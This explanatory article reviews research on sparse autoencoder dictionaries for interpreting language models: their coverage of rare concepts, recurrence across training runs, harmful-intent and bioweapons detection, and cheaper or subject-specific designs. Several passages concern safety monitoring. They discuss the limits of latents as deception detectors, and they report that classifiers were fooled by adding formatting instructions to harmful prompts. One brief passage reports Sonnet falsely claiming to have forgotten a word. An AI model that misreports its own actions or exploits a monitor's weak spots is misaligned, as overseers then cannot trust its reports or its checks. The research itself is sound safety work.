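The total also depends on how similar two labels have to be to count as a match. AIZI matched a latent for criminal behaviour with one for violence, discrimination and other offensive concepts, but counted phishing as unmatched even though the list includes a 34M latent for scam emails. He also found no match for betrayal and double-crossing, although the list has a 34M latent for people who reveal their true goals after a triggering event. Accepting these two matches would raise the total from seven to nine.

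Some of the remaining latents may have split, as the San Francisco latent did. A broad latent for "traps or surprise attacks" could have become several narrower ones with quite different labels. The frequency results suggest that most of the 15 concepts should have had some latent in the 34M dictionary. A concept has to be about 11 times more common to have an even chance of a latent in the 1M dictionary than in the 34M dictionary.

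### Recurrence across training runs

The tally compared dictionaries of different sizes, so it could not isolate the effect of the random seed. Paulo and Belrose isolated it by using SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They also compared the latents' directions, so they did not have to judge whether two labels meant the same thing.

The Hungarian algorithm matched the latents by finding the pairing with the highest average similarity. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A latent counted as shared if its similarity to its match was at least 0.7.

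Two SAEs on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, but some latents must appear in almost every run and others in hardly any. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other runs, but the real share was about 35%.

These nine SAEs had about 33,000 latents each, and more than 100,000 of the combined total appeared in only one run. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Combining several runs would therefore find more features, but there is no sign that this would produce a complete list.

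One of the clearer unmatched latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given a description of this latent scored 0.865 out of 1 at distinguishing text that activated it from other text, compared with an average of 0.72 for all latents. The latent paired with it in another run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to short groups of letters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

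These results support AIZI's concern about the random seed better than his own tally does, especially for rare features. But the overlap may be higher for Sonnet. Earlier studies found that small SAEs of Anthropic's type on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents, and longer training also increased the overlap.

An unmatched latent also doesn't prove that the other SAE lost the information, because two SAEs can divide the same activations differently. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as an exhaustive list of the features a model uses.

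### Relevant text that did not activate the latents

Even if a dictionary has a latent for a dangerous concept, the latent may be inactive when the concept comes up. AIZI suggested testing this by searching a large body of text for "Golden Gate Bridge" and seeing how often the bridge latent was active on those words.

The sensitivity test that Anthropic published in July 2024 was broader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each snippet's relevance to a concept from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept the snippets that scored at least 9. They used a lenient standard for detection, counting a latent as detecting the concept if it was active, even weakly, on any of a snippet's 128 tokens.

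The Golden Gate Bridge latent was too rare to test, but the researchers examined the latents for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. All three were inactive on most of the relevant snippets. The brain sciences latent was inactive on a passage about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from regrowing, although Claude gave the passage a 10. The transit latent was inactive on a discussion of tunnel-boring machines, and the tourism latent was inactive on a description of Angkor Wat.

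The three latents ranked between roughly the top 0.1% and the top 10% of their dictionaries by the number of relevant snippets that activated them. In a dictionary of a million latents, about 1,000 rank above one at the 0.1% mark. Many of those could be poor detectors, because a latent active on nearly all text would rank at the top without identifying anything.

For brain sciences, the latent that responded to the most snippets seemed to represent experimental methods in studies of people. For transit, the latent that responded to the most snippets was hard to interpret. For tourism, the researchers found a much better latent, which responded to the history of tourist attractions and was active in every snippet that scored at least 9. The dictionary therefore contained a good detector for text highly relevant to tourist attractions, but Anthropic's original paper had highlighted a different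 latent.

The researchers also checked whether several latents could cover a concept together. Another latent was often active near the word "brain" where the brain sciences latent was not, and different latents covered different kinds of snippets. But the researchers could not account for every clear example of a concept with a combination of interpretable latents. They wrote that, in the worst case, the dictionaries may lack part of what Sonnet knows about these topics, because of "dark matter" or some other fundamental problem.

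There are also less serious explanations. The researchers looked for combinations by hand and may have missed some. A label can also be broader than the pattern a latent has learned, as Templeton and colleagues warned. The brain sciences latent responded strongly to neuroscience books and courses, so "brain sciences" may describe it poorly, and its failure on nerve fibres may be weak evidence of what the dictionary lacks.

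The test included no safety concepts. The safety list has a dozen latents from the 34M dictionary for weapons of mass destruction and other catastrophes, and monitoring all of them would probably miss less than monitoring one. But the test gives no reason to assume that even the full group would respond to every relevant conversation.

### Choosing the concept before looking for a latent

On the day Anthropic published the Sonnet paper, an AI safety researcher compared it with ten predictions made earlier that month and judged that only three had come true. The main criticism was that Anthropic relied on hand-picked examples and had not shown that SAEs were competitive with other methods on practical tasks. A better experiment would be to choose a set of changes to a model first, then test whether SAEs could make them.

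A demonstration that begins with a latent is limited as evidence of coverage because it can't show how often a search for a needed latent would fail. An experiment by Templeton and colleagues illustrates this problem. They compared two ways of steering a model, which means changing its behaviour by altering its activations. One used their latents, and the other was a simpler method. The simpler method takes the average activations on a few examples of a concept, subtracts the average on other examples, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations.

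The researchers tried this on seven concepts. The simpler method worked about as well as the latent for two, and only the latent gave useful results for the other five. But they had chosen the seven because steering with the latent already worked, so the test excluded every concept with no suitable latent. They noted that the simpler method might match or outperform the latent with more examples.

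Several people replied that the criticism was too harsh. They argued that it was important to know whether SAEs work on large models at all, and that Anthropic had been open about how much work remained. One thought the steering experiments already counted as a practical task. The critic answered that the experiments were good but had no baseline to show whether SAEs were better than existing ways of changing a model.

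### Detecting harmful intent in Gemma 2

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an experiment that did start from a chosen concept. They wanted to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, including jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals.

The experiment used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked the model to count the words in that text or do a similar task, so a detector could not rely on alarming vocabulary.

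A linear probe trained directly on the activations ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one with probability 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single direction in Gemma 2's activations was therefore enough to recognise harmful intent.

No single latent from the Gemma Scope SAEs could separate even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The original SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, so the researchers trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap with the probe.

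Smith and colleagues listed several possible reasons. The dictionary might lack directions needed to recognise harmful intent, or the SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form. Harmful intent might also not be a simple combination of the model's features, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no short list of latents for it. Or the dictionary might represent misleading patterns in the training prompts just as well as the real signal. They guessed that several of these were true.

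To see whether the SAEs had lost relevant information, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, the probe's performance fell by less than 0.001 on the training prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data reduced the drop on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039.

The dictionary therefore lost some information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts. On the training prompts, though, the reconstruction kept nearly everything the probe needed, so lost information can't explain why single latents failed there. The information was spread over many latents, so someone looking for a single "harmful intent" latent would have found nothing reliable.

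The probe may have combined several features, so the comparison does not directly test whether the dictionary is complete. Smith and colleagues also became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. They still concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts needed for an important task. Partly because of this result and negative results from other groups, their team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority.

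The latents did help the researchers find a flaw in an early version of the training prompts. One of the latents that best separated the harmless prompts from the rest seemed to respond to question marks. This led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions, which could also have misled the linear probe. They corrected the prompts before the final comparison.

### What an inactive latent shows about a model's safety

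An incomplete dictionary can also reveal something unexpected about a model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet wrote that it had done so, although it cannot forget a word on request. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. When the researchers set the latent to twice its normal maximum, Sonnet's answer included the word and an explanation that it couldn't forget it. The researchers said they might not have predicted this latent in advance.

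An active latent is still only a clue to what the model is doing. A latent for deception may be active because the model is processing text about a lie. Templeton and colleagues stress the difference between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying.

If no relevant latent is active, the evidence is usually weaker. Let $p$ be the chance, before any check, that a model is deceiving its user. Let $c$ be the chance that the dictionary has a suitable latent and $s$ the chance that this latent is active when the deception occurs. If there are no false alarms, the chance of deception after a check that finds nothing is

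$$\frac{p\,(1-cs)}{1-p\,cs}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%, $c$ is 60% (as for the London boroughs), and $s$ is 50%. The check would then catch 30% of cases, and finding nothing would lower the chance of deception only from 10% to about 7%. If $c$ and $s$ were both 95%, the chance would fall to about 1%. These values are illustrative, and the right ones could differ greatly between concepts.

$c$ is probably close to 100% for deception as a general topic, because the 34M list has several latents for people who trick or mislead others. It could be much lower for a model deceiving its own user, because the Sonnet SAEs weren't trained on conversations in the assistant format. Rare concepts are also likely to be missing, even dangerous ones.

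Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many plausibly could be. They hoped to study which features have to be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Such work might one day support a claim, they suggested, that controlling certain features provides "high assurance" that Claude will not give this advice. Testing that claim would require many cases in which the model is known to give dangerous advice, including cases the researchers did not use to choose the latents. Templeton and colleagues also warned that some results could change if an SAE grouped detailed concepts about dishonesty into latents differently, although they had seen no evidence of this. AIZI was more pessimistic about whether SAEs could find specific features.

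## Cheaper dictionaries and dictionaries for one subject

Templeton and colleagues suggested two ways to find more features with the same compute. One is to reduce the compute used per latent, for example with a mixture of experts, a network that uses only a few of its parts on each token. The other is to learn rare features from less data. Researchers have since tried both, mostly on models much smaller than Sonnet.

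### A router and many small dictionaries

An ordinary SAE's whole encoder has to run on every token, even if the software skips inactive latents. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this work by dividing the dictionary into small SAEs called experts and running only one per token.

A router chooses the expert. It turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a probability for each of the $N$ experts:

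$$\mathbf{p}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{softmax}\left(\mathbf{W}_{router}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{router})\right)$$

The softmax function converts a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The expert with the highest probability, $i^*$, then reconstructs the activations with the TopK rule that OpenAI used for GPT-4:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = p_{i^*}(\mathbf{x})\,E_{i^*}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{b}$$

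Here $E_{i^*}$ is the chosen expert's output and $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned constant. Multiplying by the probability makes it possible to train the router, because the probability changes smoothly with the router's weights. Picking the largest probability is an all-or-nothing choice, so it provides no signal about how to adjust those weights.

The router could still send almost everything to a few experts and leave the others idle. To prevent this, the training loss includes an extra term:

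$$L_{aux} = N\,(f_1P_1 + f_2P_2 + \dots + f_NP_N)$$

$f_i$ is the share of activations that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. If eight experts are used equally, the term is 8 × 8 × (1/8 × 1/8) = 1. If one expert received every activation with a probability of 1, the term would be 8.

For $M$ latents and activations with $d$ dimensions, training an ordinary SAE takes about $6 \times 2Md$ operations per token. A Switch SAE takes

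$$6\left(dN + \frac{2Md}{N}\right)$$

where $dN$ is the number of weights in the router. Mudide and colleagues describe the saving with 128 experts as up to 128-fold. In their experiment with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, their own formula gives 96-fold, because the router accounts for a quarter of the remaining operations. With a billion latents, the router's share would be negligible.

The reduction in compute is smaller at equal error, because a Switch SAE needs more latents to reconstruct the activations equally well. On GPT-2 Small, with 32 latents active per token, Switch SAEs could often match the error of ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. With the same number of latents, their error was consistently higher. The difference was small in the residual stream, where Anthropic trained its Sonnet dictionaries. At one layer of the larger model Gemma 2 2B, a Switch SAE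 with eight experts explained 95.5% of the variance, compared with 96.1% for a TopK SAE. The difference was larger for MLP outputs. In one layer of GPT-2, a Switch SAE explained 73.3% of the variance and a TopK SAE explained 78.2%.

Mudide and colleagues attribute the loss partly to duplicated latents. Features do not divide into groups that never appear together, so if one expert handles travel writing and another handles engineering, both may need a latent for bridges. In Switch SAEs, 5% to 10% of latents had a near copy (another latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9), while the TopK SAEs had essentially none. Results from a test of how well explanations predict a latent's activity also suggested that the duplicates tend to be frequent features. If so, they take up latents that could have represented rare ones.

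In the earlier example of a billion latents on a 70-billion-parameter model, one layer took about 16 times the model's training compute, and all 80 layers took 1,250 times the training compute. With 128 experts, these multiples would fall to about one-eighth and ten. But routing only reduces the compute per token, not the number of tokens an SAE needs. It could even increase that number, because if the router split the mentions of a coffee shop evenly among four experts, each expert would receive only a quarter of them.

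### Later designs

The most direct successor is Scale SAE, introduced in *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It uses at least two experts per token, pools their latents and keeps the strongest ones overall. It also splits each expert's encoder weights into the average over its latents and each latent's deviation from that average, then multiplies the deviations by a learned factor. This factor always grew above 1 in training, which made the latents within an expert differ more from one another.

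Xu and colleagues report 24% lower error and 99% less redundancy than earlier mixture-of-experts SAEs. The drop in redundancy matters less than it seems to, because if at most 10% of a Switch SAE's latents are near copies, removing every copy frees at most a tenth of the dictionary.

The error comparison also has a problem, because Xu and colleagues' Switch SAE seems to have trained badly. It had 24,576 latents in 32 experts but did no better than a TopK SAE with only 768 latents. Mudide and colleagues had trained a Switch SAE with the same numbers of latents and experts on the same layer of GPT-2, and found it only slightly worse than a TopK SAE with all 24,576. Bad training would explain the difference, and Xu and colleagues do report that training with a single active expert was unstable. Using two experts may well be an improvement, but its size is uncertain.

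Some language models are themselves mixtures of experts and already contain a trained router. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) reuse that router to select dictionaries for each token. They studied one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which sends each token to eight of 128 experts, and gave each expert its own dictionary of 512 latents. The encoder is limited to the 4,096 latents of the eight active experts, out of 65,536.

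After training on 10 million tokens, this design explained 51.8% of the variance of the experts' outputs. A control of the same size, which selected from all 65,536 latents without using the experts' identities, explained 48.1%. When Bistras and Johnson shuffled the link between experts and dictionaries for each passage, the result fell to 38.7%. Part of the advantage is geometric. Each expert can write to at most a quarter of the available dimensions, so knowing the expert narrows the possible directions.

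The new design took about 10% longer to train than the control, despite needing far fewer encoder operations. The experiment was also too short to test rare features, because a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would most likely be absent from 10 million.

In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) reduce the encoder's computation in a different way. They arrange simpler detectors in two small groups and create a latent for each pair of detectors, one from each group. A latent can be active only if both of its detectors are. Two groups of four detectors give 16 latents for the encoder computation of eight. This method reduced encoder operations by more than 40% while lowering explained variance by less than 1%, and it also worked in combination with a Switch SAE. Larger groups would save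 more computation, but most pairs of detectors may not match anything in the model. For example, a latent for each pairing of "coffee shop" with a neighbourhood would not show that the model has a feature for each shop.

### Attribution SAEs

The second approach is to learn from less data, and for this Templeton and colleagues suggested attribution SAEs. These would learn from both the model's activations and its gradients, which measure how a small change in the activations would affect the model's output. They hoped the gradients would let an SAE learn a feature from fewer examples.

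The training recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 includes no such information. Its loss combines the reconstruction error, a penalty on active latents, and a small term that gives inactive latents a training signal. The researchers found this last term extremely helpful against dead latents. The recipe does not show whether Anthropic abandoned attribution SAEs or kept working on them separately. Most of the published progress on rare features has come from changing the training text instead.

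### More bioweapons text in the training data

In September 2024, Anthropic reported that its researchers had searched Sonnet's 34M dictionary for latents specific to bioweapons and found few. The most relevant ones responded to resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about bioweapons to the SAE's training data.

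The latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts now responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to the dispersal of virus particles. Anthropic called this a potential solution to the coverage problem. The short report describes only these examples and does not include the share of bioweapons text, the size of the new dictionary, the number of relevant latents before and after, or a measure of what the dictionary lost on other subjects.

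*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses latents to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biology. It mentions a dictionary trained on a "90% bio mix". Extra biology text in the SAE's training data improved the results on every test set except one labelled "human".

The other test sets were synthetic, like the extra training text, so some of the new latents may have fitted the style of synthetic prompts. The researchers found that their classifiers relied on one latent that responded to instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in the harmless synthetic prompts. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, the classifiers rated almost all of them harmless.

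The dictionary trained on 90% biology text also did well on unfamiliar formats. On prompts in other languages and encodings, its latents ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one with probability 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that used the language model's activations directly. In Google DeepMind's test on Gemma 2, latents did worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Targeted training data may partly explain why the results differ, though the two tests also used different models and prompts.

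### Whose data sets the threshold

The frequency tests on Sonnet could not show whether rare concepts lacked latents because they were rare in the SAE's training text or because Sonnet represented them poorly. The bioweapons experiment separates these explanations because the researchers changed the SAE's training data but not Sonnet. More specific latents appeared, which suggests that Sonnet already represented this information and that the SAE's earlier data had kept it from learning those latents.

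A new latent may, however, represent a combination that was common in the added text, as with the "blue square" latent, instead of a separate feature in Sonnet. SAEs with different random starting weights also find partly different latents, so a few examples from one run could be luck. The result covers only a few concepts from one subject, and Sonnet may still represent much rarer concepts too weakly for any SAE to find.

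If the SAE's data does set the threshold, adding a small amount of text on one subject could greatly improve the dictionary's coverage of that subject. Suppose a concept appears once in 100 million tokens of ordinary text and once in 10,000 tokens of biology text. If 1% of the data were biology text, the concept would appear about once in a million tokens overall. A dictionary with 11.7 million alive latents would then probably have a latent for it, and concepts outside biology would become only 1% rarer.

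A 90% biology mix makes everything else ten times rarer. To have an even chance of getting a latent in the same dictionary, a concept outside biology would have to appear about once in 1.2 million tokens of ordinary text, instead of once in 12 million. That is close to the threshold for the 1M dictionary, so the larger dictionary would lose most of its advantage outside biology.

### What a dictionary loses on other subjects

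Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured a loss of this kind on the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. They started with an SAE trained on educational web pages and used a billion tokens to adapt it to United Nations debates. Retraining the whole SAE improved its reconstruction of the debates but made it much worse on general text.

They also tried leaving the original SAE unchanged and training a second one, with 1,024 latents, to predict its reconstruction error:

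$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \hat{\mathbf{e}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the original reconstruction and $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ is the second SAE's prediction of what is missing. The second SAE has no constant term in its decoder, so it adds nothing when none of its latents is active.

| Method | Variance explained, UN debates | Variance explained, general text |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 69.5% | 71.9% |
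| Retraining the whole SAE | 85.0% | 51.5% |
| Second SAE trained on the error | 77.4% | 71.9% |
| 1,024 new latents added to the original SAE | 77.4% | 71.6% |

As the last row shows, adding new latents and leaving the old ones unchanged worked nearly as well as predicting the error separately, although slightly more latents were active on each token. Koriagin and colleagues also combined second SAEs for chemistry, Russian and UN debates with little loss on general text.

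For Russian, 1,024 extra latents raised the variance explained from 45.5% to 72.5%. Most of that gain must come from patterns that are common in Russian text, because rare concepts contribute little to the variance. The experiment shows how to add a subject without damaging the rest of a dictionary, but it doesn't show how many of the subject's rare concepts the new latents cover.

### Dictionaries trained for one subject

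In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) target those rare concepts by taking an SAE trained on general text and training it further on one subject. They call the result a specialized SAE. A user supplies a small sample of relevant text, and a search program finds similar passages in a large collection, such as the language model's own training data. For physics, the search started from a sample of 9,200 tokens and produced 13.9 million tokens of training text.

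They compared several search methods. BM25 looks for shared words. Dense retrieval converts each passage into a vector that reflects its meaning and looks for similar vectors. TracIn then ranks the results by whether training on a passage would change the SAE in the same direction as training on the sample. Dense retrieval worked better than BM25, especially on physics text in a different format, and TracIn improved it only slightly. Repeated training on the sample itself made the SAE worse on the other format.

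To check coverage, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly makes the model predict. After specialized training, many more of the rare tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list than after further training on general text. This measure is closer to a test of coverage than reconstruction error is, but a latent that promotes a rare word isn't necessarily active when the text is about the concept the word refers to.

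They also changed the loss to give rare concepts more weight. An ordinary SAE minimises the average loss, while the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{e^{tL_1} + e^{tL_2} + \dots + e^{tL_n}}{n}\right)$$

where $L_1$ to $L_n$ are the losses on $n$ training examples and $t$ sets how much the worst examples count. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one example, about a rare concept, has a loss of 3. The average loss is 1.02, and the tilted loss with $t = 10$ is about 2.54. Reducing the rare example's loss from 3 to 2 lowers the average by 0.01 but lowers the tilted loss by about 1.

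The tilted loss gives more weight to whatever the SAE reconstructs worst, which could also be noise. In the physics test, it increased the share of rare tokens among those that the latents promoted. Latents trained with it were also easier to explain, but they tended to respond to broader ranges of text. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as giving up some precise control over concepts to miss fewer of them. Broader latents could be a disadvantage in the London borough test, which requires a latent specific to each borough.

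The largest measured gain came from specialized data without the tilted loss. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the biographies were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They then removed the latents most responsible for this and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

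| Classifier | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24.4% |
| Gender latents removed, general SAEs | 76.0% |
| Gender latents removed, specialized SAEs | 88.5% |
| General SAEs, classifier then retrained | 89.0% |
| Specialized SAEs, classifier then retrained | 89.5% |

The advantage of 12.5 percentage points shrinks to 0.5 once the classifier is retrained. Gender is also a common concept, so the test is only weak evidence about rare ones. A second comparison is more informative about dictionary size. General SAEs with an eighth of the latents reached 48.6%, and training SAEs of that size on text chosen for this narrow task raised the result to 78.8%, slightly above the full-size general SAEs.

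O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers. Their dictionaries for Gemma 2 explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size, and a fixed matrix could predict less of their remaining error. In Engels and colleagues' interpretation, the drop in predictable error suggests that fewer features were missing. Some of the latents matched specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis.

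All these dictionaries were trained on 49 million tokens, while Gemma Scope used 16 billion for its dictionaries with a million latents. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature needed for a subject. But they did not check whether each disease or drug on a list had a latent, as Templeton and colleagues did for boroughs, and lower error doesn't show that none are missing.

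### Choosing the subject in advance

Extra training text and specialized dictionaries both require someone to choose a subject and provide examples. This may take little effort, since five biographies were enough for the search in the gender experiment. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a poor sample could produce a dictionary that misses relevant concepts or inherits the sample's biases. The requirement is acceptable for bioweapons, because developers already know they want to detect that subject.

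Having to collect text about a subject is a more serious limitation for problems that nobody has anticipated. Templeton and colleagues thought they might not have predicted the internal-conflict latent that was active when Sonnet claimed to have forgotten a word. If they had not, they would have had no reason to collect text about it. Someone who has labelled examples of a concept can also train a linear probe, which doesn't require a dictionary. But a specialized dictionary can divide a chosen subject into concepts that the user did not list.

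Covering everything one subject at a time would not save compute either. A billion latents would require about a million second SAEs with 1,024 latents each. Running a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens for each one would take about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than training the single billion-latent SAE in the earlier example.

Switch SAEs and the tilted loss do not require a chosen subject. Muhamed and colleagues tried the tilted loss on general training text, and it reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. However, that SAE had only 64 latents, and the language model had a million parameters and was trained only on simple children's stories.

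## Days of the week and other continuous features: whether a complete list exists

Better training text and dictionaries that need less compute to train help researchers find more features, but a complete dictionary is possible only if the features form a definite list. Templeton and colleagues doubted whether getting "all the features" was the right frame. They also thought it quite plausible that some features are manifolds, curved shapes that span more than one dimension of the activation space. The number of features would then depend on how a researcher divided each shape.

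### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week are the best-known example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and the open model Mistral 7B arrange them in order around a circle. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day $k$ has the position

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

along two directions in the activations. This puts Sunday next to Monday, which a single direction running from Monday to Sunday could not do.

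Engels and colleagues count a feature as truly multidimensional only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into simpler parts. The circle qualifies because the squares of its two coordinates always add up to 1, so each coordinate restricts the other. Latitude and longitude don't qualify if they vary independently, and neither do dog breeds, because different breeds are not active together.

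To find such features, the researchers grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and looked at the shape of the activations that each group reconstructed. They then tested whether models use the circles they found, such as the one for days of the week. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". The researchers moved the model's position on the circle to a different day and set the rest of the activations for that word to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those for the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get, so the presence of a circle doesn't show that a model calculates with it.

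Olah discussed this work in Anthropic's July 2024 update. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the centre, along which the feature gets stronger without changing its meaning. The circle is therefore like a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, and no ray is special. A researcher could count it as one circle, two directions, seven days or infinitely many rays.

If a model used only seven separate points for the days of the week, seven ordinary features would describe them well enough. Olah suggested that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence for a continuous feature. Mistral 7B behaves this way, placing "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday.

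Nobody knows how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few they could interpret, and could not tell whether others were rare or their method had missed them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues started with concepts that vary continuously, including age, temperature and colour, and found curved shapes for them in Llama 3.1 8B. Because they chose concepts likely to have such shapes, their results don't show what share of a model's features are continuous.

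### When a continuous feature takes up many latents

Latents can only have positive strengths, so four of them, pointing in opposite directions along two axes, can reconstruct every point on a circle. Adding more latents still reduces the L1 penalty. If $n$ latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and reconstruct it exactly, their average contribution to the penalty, before multiplication by $\lambda$, is

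$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

This is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. The extra latents divide the circle into smaller pieces, which researchers call tiling, but add no information about the circle.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when tiling would use up latents that could have represented rare concepts. They treat training as a choice of how to share $N$ latents among features, with the total loss

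$$p_1L_1(n_1) + p_2L_2(n_2) + \dots, \qquad n_1 + n_2 + \dots = N$$

Here $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ appears, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss on that feature when it has $n_i$ latents. If every feature is a single direction, a second latent for the same feature does not reduce the loss. The best dictionary then gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features. This fits the pattern in Sonnet.

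For continuous features, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ and that the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A small $\beta$ means that the loss keeps falling slowly as the SAE adds latents to one feature. A large $\alpha$ means that features quickly get rarer. The number of features with at least one latent, $D$, then grows as

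$$D \propto N \ \text{ if } \alpha < \beta, \qquad D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} \ \text{ if } \beta < \alpha$$

When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, tiling common features lowers the loss more than finding rare ones, so a shrinking share of latents find new features as the dictionary grows. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary with 85 times as many latents would find only about 22 times as many features. Even a single continuous feature can cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was continuous and all the others were single directions, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

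To see which values of $\beta$ are realistic, the researchers trained SAEs on artificial shapes. On spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension.

The encoder's design probably explains the difference. Suppose a latent turns on when its match with the activations exceeds 0.9. A point in the latent's direction with strength 0.5 gives a match of 0.5, while a point 60 degrees away with strength 2 gives a match of 1. The latent would turn on only for the second point, so it cannot pick out a small piece of the shape. The circles in GPT-2 do vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues say this is probably the best argument that continuous features do not take up many latents in practice.

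Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the frequency of the $i$th most common latent fell roughly as $i^{-0.57}$ and $i^{-0.74}$, and they infer from this that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1+\alpha$, so these slopes imply a negative $\alpha$. That would put the dictionaries in the harmless case, if the latents are about as common as the features they match.

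The frequency results for Sonnet can't settle the question. In this mathematical model, the frequency of the rarest feature found is proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the harmless case and $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the harmful one. The threshold in Sonnet fell roughly as $1/N$, so either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ could be close to zero.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in real dictionaries, where it should produce many latents with nearly identical directions. The Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined did not have a large share of these. Some had 10 to 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one dictionary they checked, the neighbour was always dead. Dictionaries for the image model Inception-v1 had more near-identical pairs, but these could be duplicates rather than tiling.

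This check could miss tiling of shapes with more dimensions. If 10,000 directions are spread at random over a sphere in eight dimensions, nearest neighbours typically have a similarity of only about 0.94. The researchers leave open whether real SAEs waste many latents in this way.

### Whether latents are basic units

Even when features are single directions, dictionaries of different sizes can divide the activations differently. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, defined as unique, complete and atomic (without smaller parts).

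They have strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. When they added all the new latents from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents to one of 768, the reconstruction error fell by almost 10%. The full larger dictionary's error was about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so roughly half of the improvement came from information the smaller dictionary lacked. The rest came from replacing its existing latents with the larger dictionary's versions, which also left fewer latents active on each token. The researchers found both new and replacement latents at each of four steps up to a dictionary of 12,288.

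The evidence that latents are not atomic is the experiment that split the "Einstein" latent into more general directions. The same method split a latent for rugby into directions for sports, Ireland, words starting with R and others. These general directions closely resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Replacing them with the most similar latents from such a dictionary made the reconstructions only slightly worse. So latents in a large dictionary can be partly combinations of latents in a small one.

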